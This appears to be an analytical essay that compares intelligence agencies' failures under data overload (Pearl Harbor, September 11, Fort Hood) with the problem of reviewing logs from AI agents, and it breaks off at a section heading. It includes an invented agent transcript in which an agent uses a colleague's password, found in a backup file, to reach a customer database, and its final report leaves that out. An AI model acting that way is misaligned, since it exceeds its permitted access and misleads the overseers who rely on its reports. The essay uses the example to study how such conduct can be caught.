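# Intelligence Analysis under Data Overload as a Precedent for Reading AI Agent Records

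## Data overload in intelligence work and in AI agent records

Data overload occurs when the items that matter are such a small part of the available data that a reader struggles to find and connect them. For decades, intelligence agencies have collected more reports, intercepted messages and photographs than their staff can read. After several surprise attacks, public inquiries found usable warnings in papers the agencies already held.

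AI agents now produce a second body of material on a comparable or larger scale. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser, and it usually leaves a log of what it did. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent caused harm, or why, has to read these logs. After the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had the records of about 1,200 agents to examine. Whether the agencies' experience applies to agent logs depends on how similar the two reading tasks are.

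### The analyst's job

An intelligence analyst reads what others collect. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, describes the work as making sense of a complicated mass of information by explaining the present situation, reconstructing how it came about and predicting what comes next. According to *Staff Statement 11*, by the staff of the US commission on the September 11 attacks, the material comes from other government departments, foreign security services, human agents, intercepted communications, imagery and open sources such as foreign newspapers.

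Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, describe an intelligence analyst's working day around the turn of the century. The analyst received hundreds of emailed messages that software had selected by keyword, and often sorted them into a personal database. To answer a question about anything they had not been following, analysts had to search the organisation's far larger databases. Analysts need about seven years to become expert, and the agencies were losing experienced people. At one US Air Force centre, 30 percent of the analysts would be eligible to retire within five years. Many of their replacements would be military staff on postings of three to four years, who normally spent the first year getting clearance to see classified material.

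The same paper, whose main experiment had ten professional analysts investigate the loss of the Ariane 501 rocket, gives the standard definition of data overload. It is a condition in which a practitioner, even with help from tools and colleagues, finds it extremely hard to focus on the significant data, assemble them and combine them into a coherent assessment, because they are a small portion of a vast field. Someone who has found every relevant document can therefore still be overloaded.

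Their example is an analyst whose superiors gave him 24 hours to tell them everything he knew about the command and control structures of a country that no analyst had ever monitored. His keyword search of one database returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day, so scanning them all would take almost three days. Even if he worked all 24 hours without sleep, that rate would leave him less than six seconds for each message.

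He could have narrowed the search, and two measures describe what he would gain and lose. Recall is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Precision is the share of the found items that are relevant. Both matter, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the whole set before anyone considers any evidence. Suppose that 42 of the 42,000 documents truly matter, a base rate of one in a thousand, and that a very good filter catches 90 percent of them while wrongly passing only 5 percent of the rest. It returns about 38 relevant documents and about 2,100 irrelevant ones. Precision is then under 2 percent, and the analyst still has to recognise the 38 when he comes to them. (The numbers are invented, but any search for something rare runs into the same arithmetic.)

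### What an agent leaves behind

An agent record is anything an agent's work leaves behind: transcripts, logs of the tools it called, messages to people or other agents, and files. A transcript records one run step by step, including the agent's actions, their outputs and, where the developer keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. Here is an invented excerpt from a run in which a company asked an agent to fix a failing test in its billing software.

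| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 211 | reasoning | The test needs a database login. The task did not include one. |
| 212 | command | Search all folders for the word "password" |
| 212 | output | 3 matches, one of them in maria/old_backup/settings.txt |
| 213 | command | Open maria/old_backup/settings.txt |
| 213 | output | A user name and a password |
| 214 | reasoning | This login should work. I will use it so that the test can run. |
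| 215 | command | Connect to the customer database as "maria" and run the test |
| 215 | output | Connected. 1 test passed. |
| 216 | final message | The billing test now passes. |

A run can go on for hundreds of steps like these, most of them routine, such as opening a file. A security team would care about the use of a colleague's password at steps 214 and 215, but the final message leaves it out. A reader who checked only final messages would count this run as a success.

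Nobody can read thousands of transcripts at this level of detail, so people increasingly use an analysis agent, an AI agent that reads and summarises the records of other agents. Analysis agents are the natural successor to keyword search, and their users again face the question of what a machine can safely leave out.

### Why overload persists

Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force, asked why each new round of technology left people about as overloaded as before. They found that designers commonly saw the problem either as clutter, and took items off the screen, or as a workload bottleneck, and handed some of the reading to software. They thought the second approach was useful but limited. The root problem, in their view, was that an item's relevance depends on the other data, on what else is happening or could be, and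 on what the reader is trying to find out.

Their clearest example was the 1997 civil war in Zaire. Many reports recorded that a town had fallen to the rebels, but the significance differed from town to town. The fall of Lubutu meant that the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group. Lubumbashi mattered for control of mineral resources, and Kasindi mattered because Uganda, an ally of the rebels, had crossed the border. The fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government forces effectively. A filter for fallen towns would have returned all four reports without identifying why each mattered. The war also changed the value of old reports. Those on an opposition figure named Kabila had seemed minor for years, until he emerged as the rebels' leader and his earlier ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda became one of the keys to understanding events.

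Filtering fails as a general solution because in some situations the filter removes exactly the item that matters. A fixed ranking by importance has the same defect. More display space doesn't help much, because items moved to a second screen are only useful to someone who already suspects they are worth opening. Software that decides what is important needs a source of context. Woods and colleagues recall diagnostic programs of the mid-1980s that watched live sensor data, pursued every change in the readings and were soon overwhelmed. Engineers fixed them by adding a layer that first identified which changes were unexpected, which required a model of how the monitored process should behave.

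Such a model is hard to build for intelligence work. A reactor's pressures and temperatures have normal ranges, but people can argue at length over what is abnormal in a civil war. The people being watched may also realise it and try to deceive the analysts.

The report draws its diagnosis from studies of control rooms, cockpits and operating theatres and from interviews with analysts, but it doesn't test its claims against a rival account. Some of it has also aged. Its criticism that search engines count words, and so confuse the European Space Agency with the Executive Suite Association, was fair in 1998, but a present-day language model reading the whole passage would seldom make that mistake. The central claim doesn't depend on bad software, though. In the billing transcript, Maria may have told her team to use that login, or she may have left the company a year ago and never known about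 it. Even a skilled reader can't tell which, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer. An analysis agent can only judge step 215 correctly if someone supplies the company's access rules.

Woods and colleagues recommended organising data around how the thing under study works, highlighting departures from what one would expect, and keeping everything else within easy reach. Of these recommendations, the last is the easiest for a summary to violate.

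### Signal, noise and the building of an explanation

The vocabulary for discussing missed warnings comes largely from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), in which she asked how Japan could surprise the United States in December 1941 when American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. She distinguished signals, the items that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of items that did not. She concluded that the failure came from "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not a lack of relevant ones (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). The analysts also worked in separate military services, each with a different part of the information.

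Much of the noise before Pearl Harbor was sensible evidence for something else. In late 1941 American officials expected a Japanese attack, and they judged Southeast Asia the most likely target. Japan did strike there, within hours of Pearl Harbor, so a report that pointed to Malaya was a signal of that attack but noise to a reader worried about Hawaii. In Wohlstetter's account, even the items that later looked like unequivocal warnings were ambiguous at the time, and some fitted poorly with an attack on Hawaii. This makes her distinction between signal and noise a little awkward to use in practice, since analysts have to judge items before the outcome and nobody can know which were signals until afterward.

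Sensemaking is the analyst's work of finding relevant items, fitting them into an explanation and revising it as more turns up. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, two researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center, described it in 2005 as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches the sources, sets possibly useful documents aside in a "shoebox", and extracts the significant passages into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges that evidence into a structure such as a timeline or a chart of who knows whom, builds hypotheses from it, and finally writes up a case for others.

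Analysts work through the loops in both directions. A new document can upset a hypothesis, and a new hypothesis sends the analyst back to the sources for documents that nobody had a reason to want before, as with Kabila's old file. Errors in each loop can reinforce errors in the other. An analyst with a favoured explanation searches for evidence that fits it, finds some, and grows more confident. Agencies have tried to guard against this with structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for laying out and checking reasoning. In a prominent one, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), analysts score how well each item of evidence fits several hypotheses and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

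### Five stages of loss

A warning has to travel some distance before it does any good. Woods and colleagues trace part of the route, from events in the world to reports on them, to the sample of reports that an analyst opens, to the passages the analyst selects, to the finished product. Something can drop out at every link. For comparing cases it is convenient to add what happens after the analyst has finished, and to speak of five stages of loss. (The division is a working device for that comparison. It is not an established model from the literature.)

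Suppose an analyst already has some reason to watch a freighter, the *Halvard*, and a dockworker overhears that it will bring explosives into port on Friday.

1. Collection: the dockworker tells a guard, who doesn't write it down. No file anywhere holds the warning.
2. Retrieval: the guard writes a report but spells the name "Halvart", and the analyst's search for "Halvard" misses it.
3. Recognition: the analyst opens the report and takes it for another rumour about smuggled cigarettes, of which the port produces dozens a week.
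4. Passing on: the analyst grasps what it means, but secrecy rules forbid her to send it to the harbour master.
5. Action: the harbour master gets the warning on Thursday and lets the ship dock anyway, because an inspection would close the berth for a day and the last three warnings were false.

Each case has the same outcome but needs a different remedy. A better search engine would have helped only at retrieval. More informants would have helped at collection but made recognition harder, because they would also have brought in more rumours. The stages are not fully independent, because an analyst who did not suspect the *Halvard* would never have searched for its name.

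Review of the billing transcript can fail at the same points. The developer may not have kept the log. A query for deleted files won't return a run in which the agent borrowed a password. A reader may see the login and assume it was the agent's own. An analysis agent may summarize the run as "test repaired" and not pass on that the agent borrowed a password. An engineer who does learn of the password may leave the agent running because the deadline is tomorrow.

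### Hindsight bias

Nearly everything the public knows about lost warnings comes from inquiries, which begin with the outcome and are therefore prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Spellman describes the classic experiments, in which people read about the lead-up to an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Some read that the British had won, others that the Gurkhas had, and a third group was given no result. The experimenters then told everyone to ignore any result they had read. People who had read a result were still more likely to name it when asked what would have happened or what an uninformed reader would guess.

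A related experiment with anagrams suggests how the bias arises. People who had earlier seen the solution to an anagram such as FSCAR in a list of words, often without remembering it, solved the anagram faster and then misjudged how hard others would find it, because they judged by how easy it had been for them. People who saw the anagram and its solution side by side knew not to rely on their own sense of ease. They reasoned about what makes an anagram hard and predicted other people's difficulty well. Awareness can therefore help, at least with anagrams, but Spellman concludes that most reasoning errors appear in experts as well as novices and resist attempts to train them away.

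The 9/11 Commission was alert to the danger of hindsight. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, opens by quoting Wohlstetter's remark that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The commissioners set out to ask whether an insight that seemed obvious to them would have meant anything to people at the time. The chapter also reports the testimony of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official, that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when threat warnings numbered in the tens of thousands and probably hundreds of thousands.

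Part of the distortion comes from the method, so it affects even well-intentioned investigators. An investigator who knows the ship's name can search the database for it and find the right report in a minute, but the analyst didn't have that search term. The investigator also has little reason to pull the other reports about cargoes that week, which came to nothing. Without them, the investigator can't see the base rate, and the one true warning seems to stand alone.

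This does not excuse every failure. If someone read the report at the time, understood it and marked it urgent, then its meaning was clear before the event, and the investigator can prove this from dated documents. Where no such document exists, the fairer test is to collect all the items that looked the same on the day before the event and count how many led to anything. Intelligence inquiries can seldom do this thoroughly because the files are classified and held by several agencies. Someone investigating AI agents has a better chance, provided the developer kept the uneventful runs. They can run the query that found the borrowed password in the bad run on ten thousand ordinary runs. The more often the same behaviour appears in those, the weaker a warning it was.

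## September 11: what the agencies held and what became of it

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, the terrorist network led by Usama Bin Ladin, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. The two congressional intelligence committees held a Joint Inquiry into what the government had known. The 9/11 Commission then reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people. The inspectors general of the CIA and of the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, examined their own agencies. Investigators could establish who had opened many of the warnings and what those readers did next, because the agencies' messages were dated and some readers' accounts could be checked against an audit of the CIA's cable databases.

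The three most important items are the trail of two future hijackers, a memo from Phoenix about flight students, and the arrest of a man learning to fly a Boeing 747.

### Mihdhar and Hazmi

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were both on the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, analysed messages linked to three men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials who read the results thought the first two might belong to "an operational cadre". According to the 9/11 Commission, the NSA's database held enough to work out Nawaf's surname. With it, the State Department would have found that it had given him a US visa in Jeddah, almost on the same day as Khalid's. But the NSA didn't search its database for the surname, because it waited for other agencies to ask and none did.

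In early January 2000, Mihdhar travelled to Kuala Lumpur for a meeting of suspected terrorists, and CIA officers learned that he had a US visa. On January 5, an FBI officer on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to tell the FBI, but nobody sent it. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), this was apparently because the message was in the wrong format or needed editing. CBS News, summarising the Justice Department's review, reported that the drafter needed approval from the deputy chief of the CIA's Bin Ladin unit and never got it. The two accounts may describe the same hold-up.

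On the same day, another officer cabled several CIA offices that the FBI had the information. That officer later couldn't recall how it had reached the FBI, and the inspector general could neither confirm the claim nor rule it out. There was no sign that anyone at the Center had checked.

The travellers flew on to Bangkok, where the watchers lost them. The head of the Bin Ladin unit still told his superiors on January 12 and January 14 that the surveillance was continuing. On January 15 both men landed in Los Angeles. According to a Commission passage quoted by Scoop, CIA officers in Kuala Lumpur some weeks later prodded their colleagues in Bangkok for more information. In early March, the Bangkok officers reported Hazmi's full name and his January 15 flight to Los Angeles.

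From then on, the CIA's files showed that one suspected terrorist had a US visa and that another had already flown to the United States. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that some 50 to 60 people read one or more of six cables about the two men's travel between January and March 2000. They included managers and junior employees, analysts and operations officers, and staff on loan from the FBI and the NSA. The count doesn't show how many of them read the Bangkok cable, and someone who read only one of the six had only a fragment of the information. But even a fragment could be enough to propose a name for the State Department's watchlist, which would have alerted embassies and border posts. Neither name went on the list until August 2001.

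The CIA could watchlist a suspected terrorist without understanding the plot. In December 1999, less than a month before the Malaysia meeting, the Counterterrorist Center reminded every CIA field office that it was required to watchlist suspected terrorists and explained how. The inspector general blamed the failure to do so on excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement, and concluded that there was "no coherent, functioning watchlisting program".

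Officers whom the report criticised disputed it in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*. They objected that they initially had ten days to answer an investigation that had taken years, and said they had found serious problems with almost every charge they were able to research. But the Commission independently reached much the same finding about the Bangkok cable. Several people in the Bin Ladin unit opened it in March 2000 and did nothing. The officer who had followed the trail in January had moved on to other work.

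The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, its chapter on the summer of 2001, identifies four occasions that year when the CIA or the FBI could have picked up the trail again. In January, a source shared by the two agencies said he was 90 percent certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad. Khallad was a senior al Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole* in October 2000, so his presence made Mihdhar look more dangerous. But the source spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate for the FBI agent working with him. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the agent could not access.

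In May, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", was wondering where al Qaeda would attack, so he reread the old cables, including the ones about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and never asked his FBI counterpart whether the men might be in the United States.

The third chance came on June 11, when an FBI analyst, "Jane", showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to New York agents working on the *Cole* case. The agents asked why the men had been followed and where the other pictures were. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but she didn't share them because their release to criminal investigators was restricted. A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad but didn't mention them.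 He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar, who had left the United States a year earlier, received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Ladin unit, to review the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She began on July 24 and found a cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On August 21 she found the Bangkok cable and immediately understood what it meant. The next day, the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. By August 24 both men were on the watchlist.

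The search inside the country went slowly. Jane sent the request to the FBI's New York office on August 28 and marked it "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. She told an agent on the *Cole* case that he couldn't take part because of "the wall", the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigation. He answered angrily that "someday someone will die". The Commission later concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules and that he could have joined the search. The New York office assigned the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York databases and the hotel on Mihdhar's entry form, and on September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles.

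An earlier listing might not have stopped the attacks. Al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot. But the two men had used their real names in the United States, and the Commission thought the FBI might have found them with more resources, a different approach and some luck. The FBI could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and their detention might have derailed the plan.

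### The Phoenix memo

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents in New York. He had noticed an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" attending civil aviation schools in Arizona, and he raised the possibility that Bin Ladin was sending students there as a coordinated effort. He asked headquarters to compile a list of aviation schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and seek authority to obtain visa information on the schools' applicants.

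Headquarters did none of this. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) reports that the memo was assigned to two units, one for radical fundamentalists and one for Bin Ladin. Headquarters forwarded it to one field office, and New York took no action. The managers of both units were among the addressees but did not see the memo until after the attacks. The inspector general found that the system for assigning and managing work was ineffective, strategic analysis was weak, and information flowed poorly.

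The Joint Inquiry also criticised the FBI's software. The electronic case system sent memos to whoever was assigned to follow them up, but didn't ensure that every addressee received them. Agents found the system awkward to search. In August, investigators in the Minneapolis office were looking into another flight student and didn't know the memo was in the FBI's files.

Williams's memo did not come close to predicting September 11, despite its reputation. He was worried that someone would plant a bomb on an aircraft, as in the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. He wasn't thinking of suicide pilots, and his references to aviation training extended to aeronautical engineering. The FBI's circular on the Minneapolis student included a comment from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that Middle Easterners often trained at American flight schools, so a visa check would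 probably have produced a long list of innocent people. The 9/11 Commission didn't believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the memo might have made the FBI take the Minneapolis case more seriously.

### The arrest of Moussaoui

That student was Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national. On August 13, 2001, he started training on a Boeing 747 simulator at a flight school in Eagan, Minnesota. He knew little about flying and said he did not intend to become a commercial pilot. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation two days later. The case agent learned that Moussaoui held jihadist beliefs, had $32,000 in the bank that he couldn't plausibly explain, and became agitated when asked about travel near Pakistan. The agent concluded that Moussaoui was an extremist "preparing for some future act", and suspected he might be planning to hijack a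 plane. Moussaoui had overstayed his visa, so the immigration service arrested him.

The agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. They doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant, so they sought one under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. For that they needed probable cause to believe he was an agent of a foreign power. French officials supplied information linking him to a rebel leader in Chechnya. FBI headquarters didn't consider this sufficient, and its lawyers declined to submit an application.

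In a heated argument, a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis had worded its request to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor said that was exactly his intention, because he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent replied that this wasn't going to happen.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, received a briefing on the Moussaoui case on August 23, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no connection to al Qaeda and regarded the case as an FBI matter. The next day the CIA described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker" in a cable to London and Paris. Yet the acting director of the FBI didn't hear of the arrest until September 11. When FBI headquarters sent the facts to six other agencies on September 4, it left out the case agent's assessment that Moussaoui planned a hijacking.

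The missing evidence of Moussaoui's link to al Qaeda could have been obtained before the attacks. The FBI's London office asked the British for information about him on August 21, but they had many other terrorism inquiries and didn't treat the request as a priority. They did so after the attacks, and on September 13 they received intelligence that he had attended an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, a would-be bomber arrested at the Canadian border in December 1999, was already cooperating with American investigators. He also recognised Moussaoui from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The Commission judged that either piece of information would have broken the deadlock over the warrant.

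### The Commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had not shared some information or pooled their analysis. People often summarise September 11 in these terms, or as a failure to "connect the dots". The Commission treated these problems, however one labels them, as symptoms of the government's inability to adapt the way it managed problems. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician in charge of the patient.

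When the Commission asked who had been responsible for managing the Mihdhar and Hazmi case, James Pavitt, the CIA's deputy director for operations, replied that everyone involved was. That answer looks inadequate given how many people had read the travel cables. They had circulated widely inside the CIA, and even the officers on loan from the FBI had seen some of them. Giving another fifty people access would have helped only if one of them had considered it their job to act. Access still mattered, because the *Cole* agents in New York did consider it their job but couldn't see the cables.

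The Commission's other main finding was that the Counterterrorist Center had not applied established methods for anticipating surprise attacks to the use of aircraft as weapons. American analysts had developed these methods in the decades after Pearl Harbor. They would imagine how an enemy might attack, list the preparations that would give the attack away, collect information on those preparations, and arrange defences. The Commission believed that doing this for aircraft would soon have revealed al Qaeda's main constraint, which was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. Suspected terrorists seeking flight training would then have been an indicator, and both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui would have matched it.

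This is plausible, though hindsight makes the right indicator easy to choose. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office had already listed a suicide hijacking among several scenarios, but judged it unlikely because it thought al Qaeda would want hostages to trade for prisoners. But terrorists had also used truck bombs and boats, and officials worried about chemical and biological weapons. Indicators for every method would have produced a great many false alarms. An indicator for suicide hijacking would have been most useful in a case like Moussaoui's, where agents already had several other reasons for suspicion.

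### Why the warnings failed: a scholarly dispute

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argued in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and the FBI failed because they hadn't adapted to the end of the Cold War. Officials and outside reviewers had identified many of the defects during the 1990s. Reform stalled because agencies resist change and politicians had little to gain from forcing it. In her view, finding the individuals who made mistakes explains little, since others in the same posts would probably have made similar ones.

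The Mihdhar and Hazmi trail fits this account best, because it ran through more than a dozen offices over twenty months and the same kind of loss recurred with different people. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General likewise concluded that systemic problems had significantly affected the FBI's handling of all three items. The account does not easily explain the variation between individuals. Mary worked in the same organisation as the people who had ignored the Bangkok cable, and she saw its significance at once.

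Richard Betts, another political scientist, had argued since 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is usually ambiguous and a remedy for one kind of error tends to encourage another. If analysts warn more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and officials will stop listening. Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that hindsight had made the attacks look more preventable than they were, and that the Commission's proposed reorganisation didn't follow from its own account of what had happened.

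The Commission's staff anticipated part of this objection in *Staff Statement 2*. They conceded that they could be accused of picking out the early NSA reports from among hundreds of items. They considered their criticism fair anyway, because at the turn of 2000 al Qaeda was the country's first national security priority and top officials were meeting about it almost daily. A cable had called these sources' links to al Qaeda "notorious". The 9/11 Commission records that during the same alert, Tenet told CIA staff overseas that "the threat could not be more real". All this evidence dates from before the attacks, so it answers the charge of hindsight fairly well for the first trail.

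Mary's reaction is further evidence, but slightly weaker than it looks, because by August 2001 the *Cole* bombing had happened and a source had placed Khallad with Mihdhar, so the Bangkok cable meant more than it had when it arrived. The failure to watchlist the two men is harder to excuse, since the watchlisting rule already covered them in early 2000.

Betts and Posner are most convincing on the Phoenix memo, which even a well-run FBI might have put aside. The memo contained a hunch about the wrong kind of attack and described behaviour that was common among innocent people, and acting on it would have taken a lot of work for an uncertain return.

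In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared successful surprise attacks with foiled plots. He concluded that general warnings about an enemy's intentions rarely prevent attacks, and that prevention requires both a precise warning about a particular attack and decision-makers who are receptive to it.

In the summer of 2001 these two conditions occurred in different places. Many senior officials were receptive, and they closed the embassy in Yemen, sent the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and helped launch operations against al Qaeda cells in some 20 countries. But the reports they received gave few specifics about time, place or method, and mostly pointed overseas. Agents in the Minneapolis field office had a named suspect, a type of aircraft and a suspected method, but they met with disbelief at headquarters. Of the three accounts,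 Dahl's explains the Moussaoui case best.

One objection to Dahl's explanation is that investigators can often make a warning more precise after it arrives. Agents in Minneapolis wanted the warrant for that purpose. If the organisation prevents the investigation, the warning stays vague, and its vagueness then becomes a reason not to investigate. In practice, Dahl's explanation therefore depends partly on Zegart's. It's also hard to measure how receptive officials were without being influenced by what they did.

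### How much was lost to volume

The amount of material was a problem. The Commission sympathized with working-level officers "drowning in information". By every account of those who worked there, the CIA's Bin Ladin unit had too much to do, and most of its officers lacked the necessary experience and training. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, wished he had had "500 analysts" looking at Bin Ladin threat information instead of two. On May 24, 2001 alone, officials dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous tip about a cell in Canada. *Staff Statement 10* lists earlier surges of threat reports around the millennium, in the summer of 2000 and during Ramadan that year, so officials had already been through several alarms.

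Some material went unread. The Joint Inquiry found that agencies had backlogs of untranslated material and too few linguists. Between September 8 and 10, 2001, the NSA intercepted communications that suggested possible terrorist activity, but it didn't translate them until after the attacks. More translators would have reached them sooner, but that probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the messages didn't indicate where, when or how anyone would attack.

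The three trails look different. Here are the main points at which each one stopped, with the stage of loss.

| What someone could have acted on | Had anyone read it? | Stage of loss |
|---|---|---|
| NSA data identifying "Nawaf", late 1999 | No; nobody requested a search | Retrieval |
| Mihdhar's US visa, January 2000 | Yes, including FBI staff at the CIA | Passing on |
| Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, March 2000 | Yes, several people | Recognition, then action |
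| Khallad's identification, January 2001 | Yes, at the CIA | Passing on |
| Facts withheld at the New York meeting, June 2001 | Yes, both analysts | Passing on |
| Search for the two men, August 2001 | Yes | Action |
| Phoenix memo, July 2001 | Yes, but not the unit managers | Passing on, then action |
| Moussaoui's arrest, August 2001 | Yes, up to the CIA's director | Action |

In seven of the eight rows, which cover the best-documented losses, someone had read the item before it was lost. The count is rough, since another reader might divide the rows differently. It also over-represents items that people had handled, because inquiries can trace a cable that someone opened more easily than a fact that nobody wrote down.

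Volume may still have contributed to these seven losses. An overworked officer may read a name in a cable and move on to the next cable without thinking about it. The CIA Office of Inspector General named workload as one cause of the watchlisting failure, so workload contributed to at least one loss that came after the information was read. But workload can't explain why Jane and Dave kept silent in New York, or why Jane turned away an experienced agent who asked to help.

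Analysts could also miss the significance of a small file, as they did with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks. In June 2001 the CIA received a report that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States for Bin Ladin. A cable that arrived on August 28 gave his nickname, Mukhtar. Since April the CIA had been studying reports that suggested an unidentified Mukhtar was planning terrorist attacks, but nobody connected them to the cable. The inspector general noted that the reporting on Mohammed's role in al Qaeda "was not voluminous". A branch whose job was to catch fugitives was responsible for him, and no unit was assigned to work out what new information about him meant.

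Similarly, the people with the leads lacked context that senior officials had. On July 5, representatives of several domestic agencies attended a briefing on the threat, and they reported being told not to share what they heard. The 9/11 Commission later spoke to FBI agents around the country and found little sign that the summer's alarm had reached anyone outside the New York office. It concluded that nobody working on the late leads had connected them to the threat reports going to the president.

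Mary's review gives some idea of how much reading the first trail required. Working in her free time, she took four weeks to find the cables on the visa and the flight, even though John had asked her to look into a specific meeting. By then the Bangkok cable had been in the CIA's files for more than seventeen months, and the attacks were three weeks away.

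## Fort Hood and Flight 253: two failures after the sharing reforms

After September 11, the US government tried to get information to the people who needed it. In 2004 Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), whose analysts were supposed to bring together everything the agencies knew about terrorism. Investigators from other departments worked alongside FBI agents in the bureau's joint terrorism task forces. Two attacks in late 2009, seven weeks apart, showed the limits of these arrangements.

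On November 5, Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas, and wounded more than 40. On December 25, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended into Detroit. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. The government already had information about both men, and much of it was available to people whose job was to read it.

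Fort Hood is the better documented case. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate independently. The Webster Commission's final report prints Hasan's messages in full. The commission's investigators interviewed all the task force staff who had handled the messages and repeated the searches on the FBI's computers.

### Two readers in San Diego

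Anwar al-Awlaki was an American-born cleric in Yemen whose English-language sermons had a wide following. The FBI's San Diego office suspected him of recruiting for violent extremism and was collecting his communications, including messages sent through his website's contact form. One agent and one analyst read this material. The agent spent about three hours a day on it and the analyst about 40 percent of his time. Nobody else at the FBI checked their decisions.

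Hasan first wrote to Awlaki on December 17, 2008, and last wrote to him on June 16, 2009. Between those dates, the two readers reviewed 7,143 documents, or 65 to 70 per working day. In the busiest periods the average rose to 132. From March 2008 to the day of the shooting, they reviewed 29,041 documents, an average of 70 to 75 per working day.

Hasan sent 16 messages and Awlaki sent two replies. These 18 items made up about a quarter of one percent of the 7,143. (Elsewhere the Webster Commission gives the total as "nearly 8,000", which hardly changes the share.)

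The analyst called the volume "crushing". If the agent read 70 documents in three hours, he had about two and a half minutes for each. That is far more than the six seconds per message available to the analyst with 42,000 search results, but the agent also had to make several decisions about every document, such as whether it needed translation or was a confidential exchange with a lawyer. Both readers had other work too, but they opened all 18 items, so volume did not cause this loss by leaving any of them unread.

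Here are some of Hasan's messages, with the label that the readers gave each one.

| Date | What Hasan wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2008 | Asked whether Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow soldiers would count as martyrs | Of interest |
| January 1, 2009 | Praised Iran's government for its outspokenness and asked about Muslim unity | Not of interest |
| January 16 and 18 | Defended Hamas's rocket fire into Israel | Not of interest |
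| February 16 | Asked for more private ways to donate to the website | Not of interest |
| February 16 | Announced a $5,000 essay prize in praise of Awlaki | Not of interest; the agent changed this to "of interest" the next day |
| February 22 | Offered to support Awlaki's projects, described his Army career and asked for help finding a wife | Not of interest |
| May 31 | Wrote that a suicide bomber who aims at enemy soldiers but also kills innocents is acceptable | Analyst: needs review. Agent: not of interest |

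No single message from Hasan contained a threat. Together, the messages showed a serving officer asking about soldiers killing their comrades, offering money to a suspected recruiter, and continuing to write for six months although he got only two short replies. In March he asked Awlaki to keep his contact details "in case you find me useful". The Webster Commission thought that Hasan's persistence might itself have changed the FBI's assessment of him, but an analyst could see that persistence only by reading the messages side by side.

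### Why nobody saw the messages together

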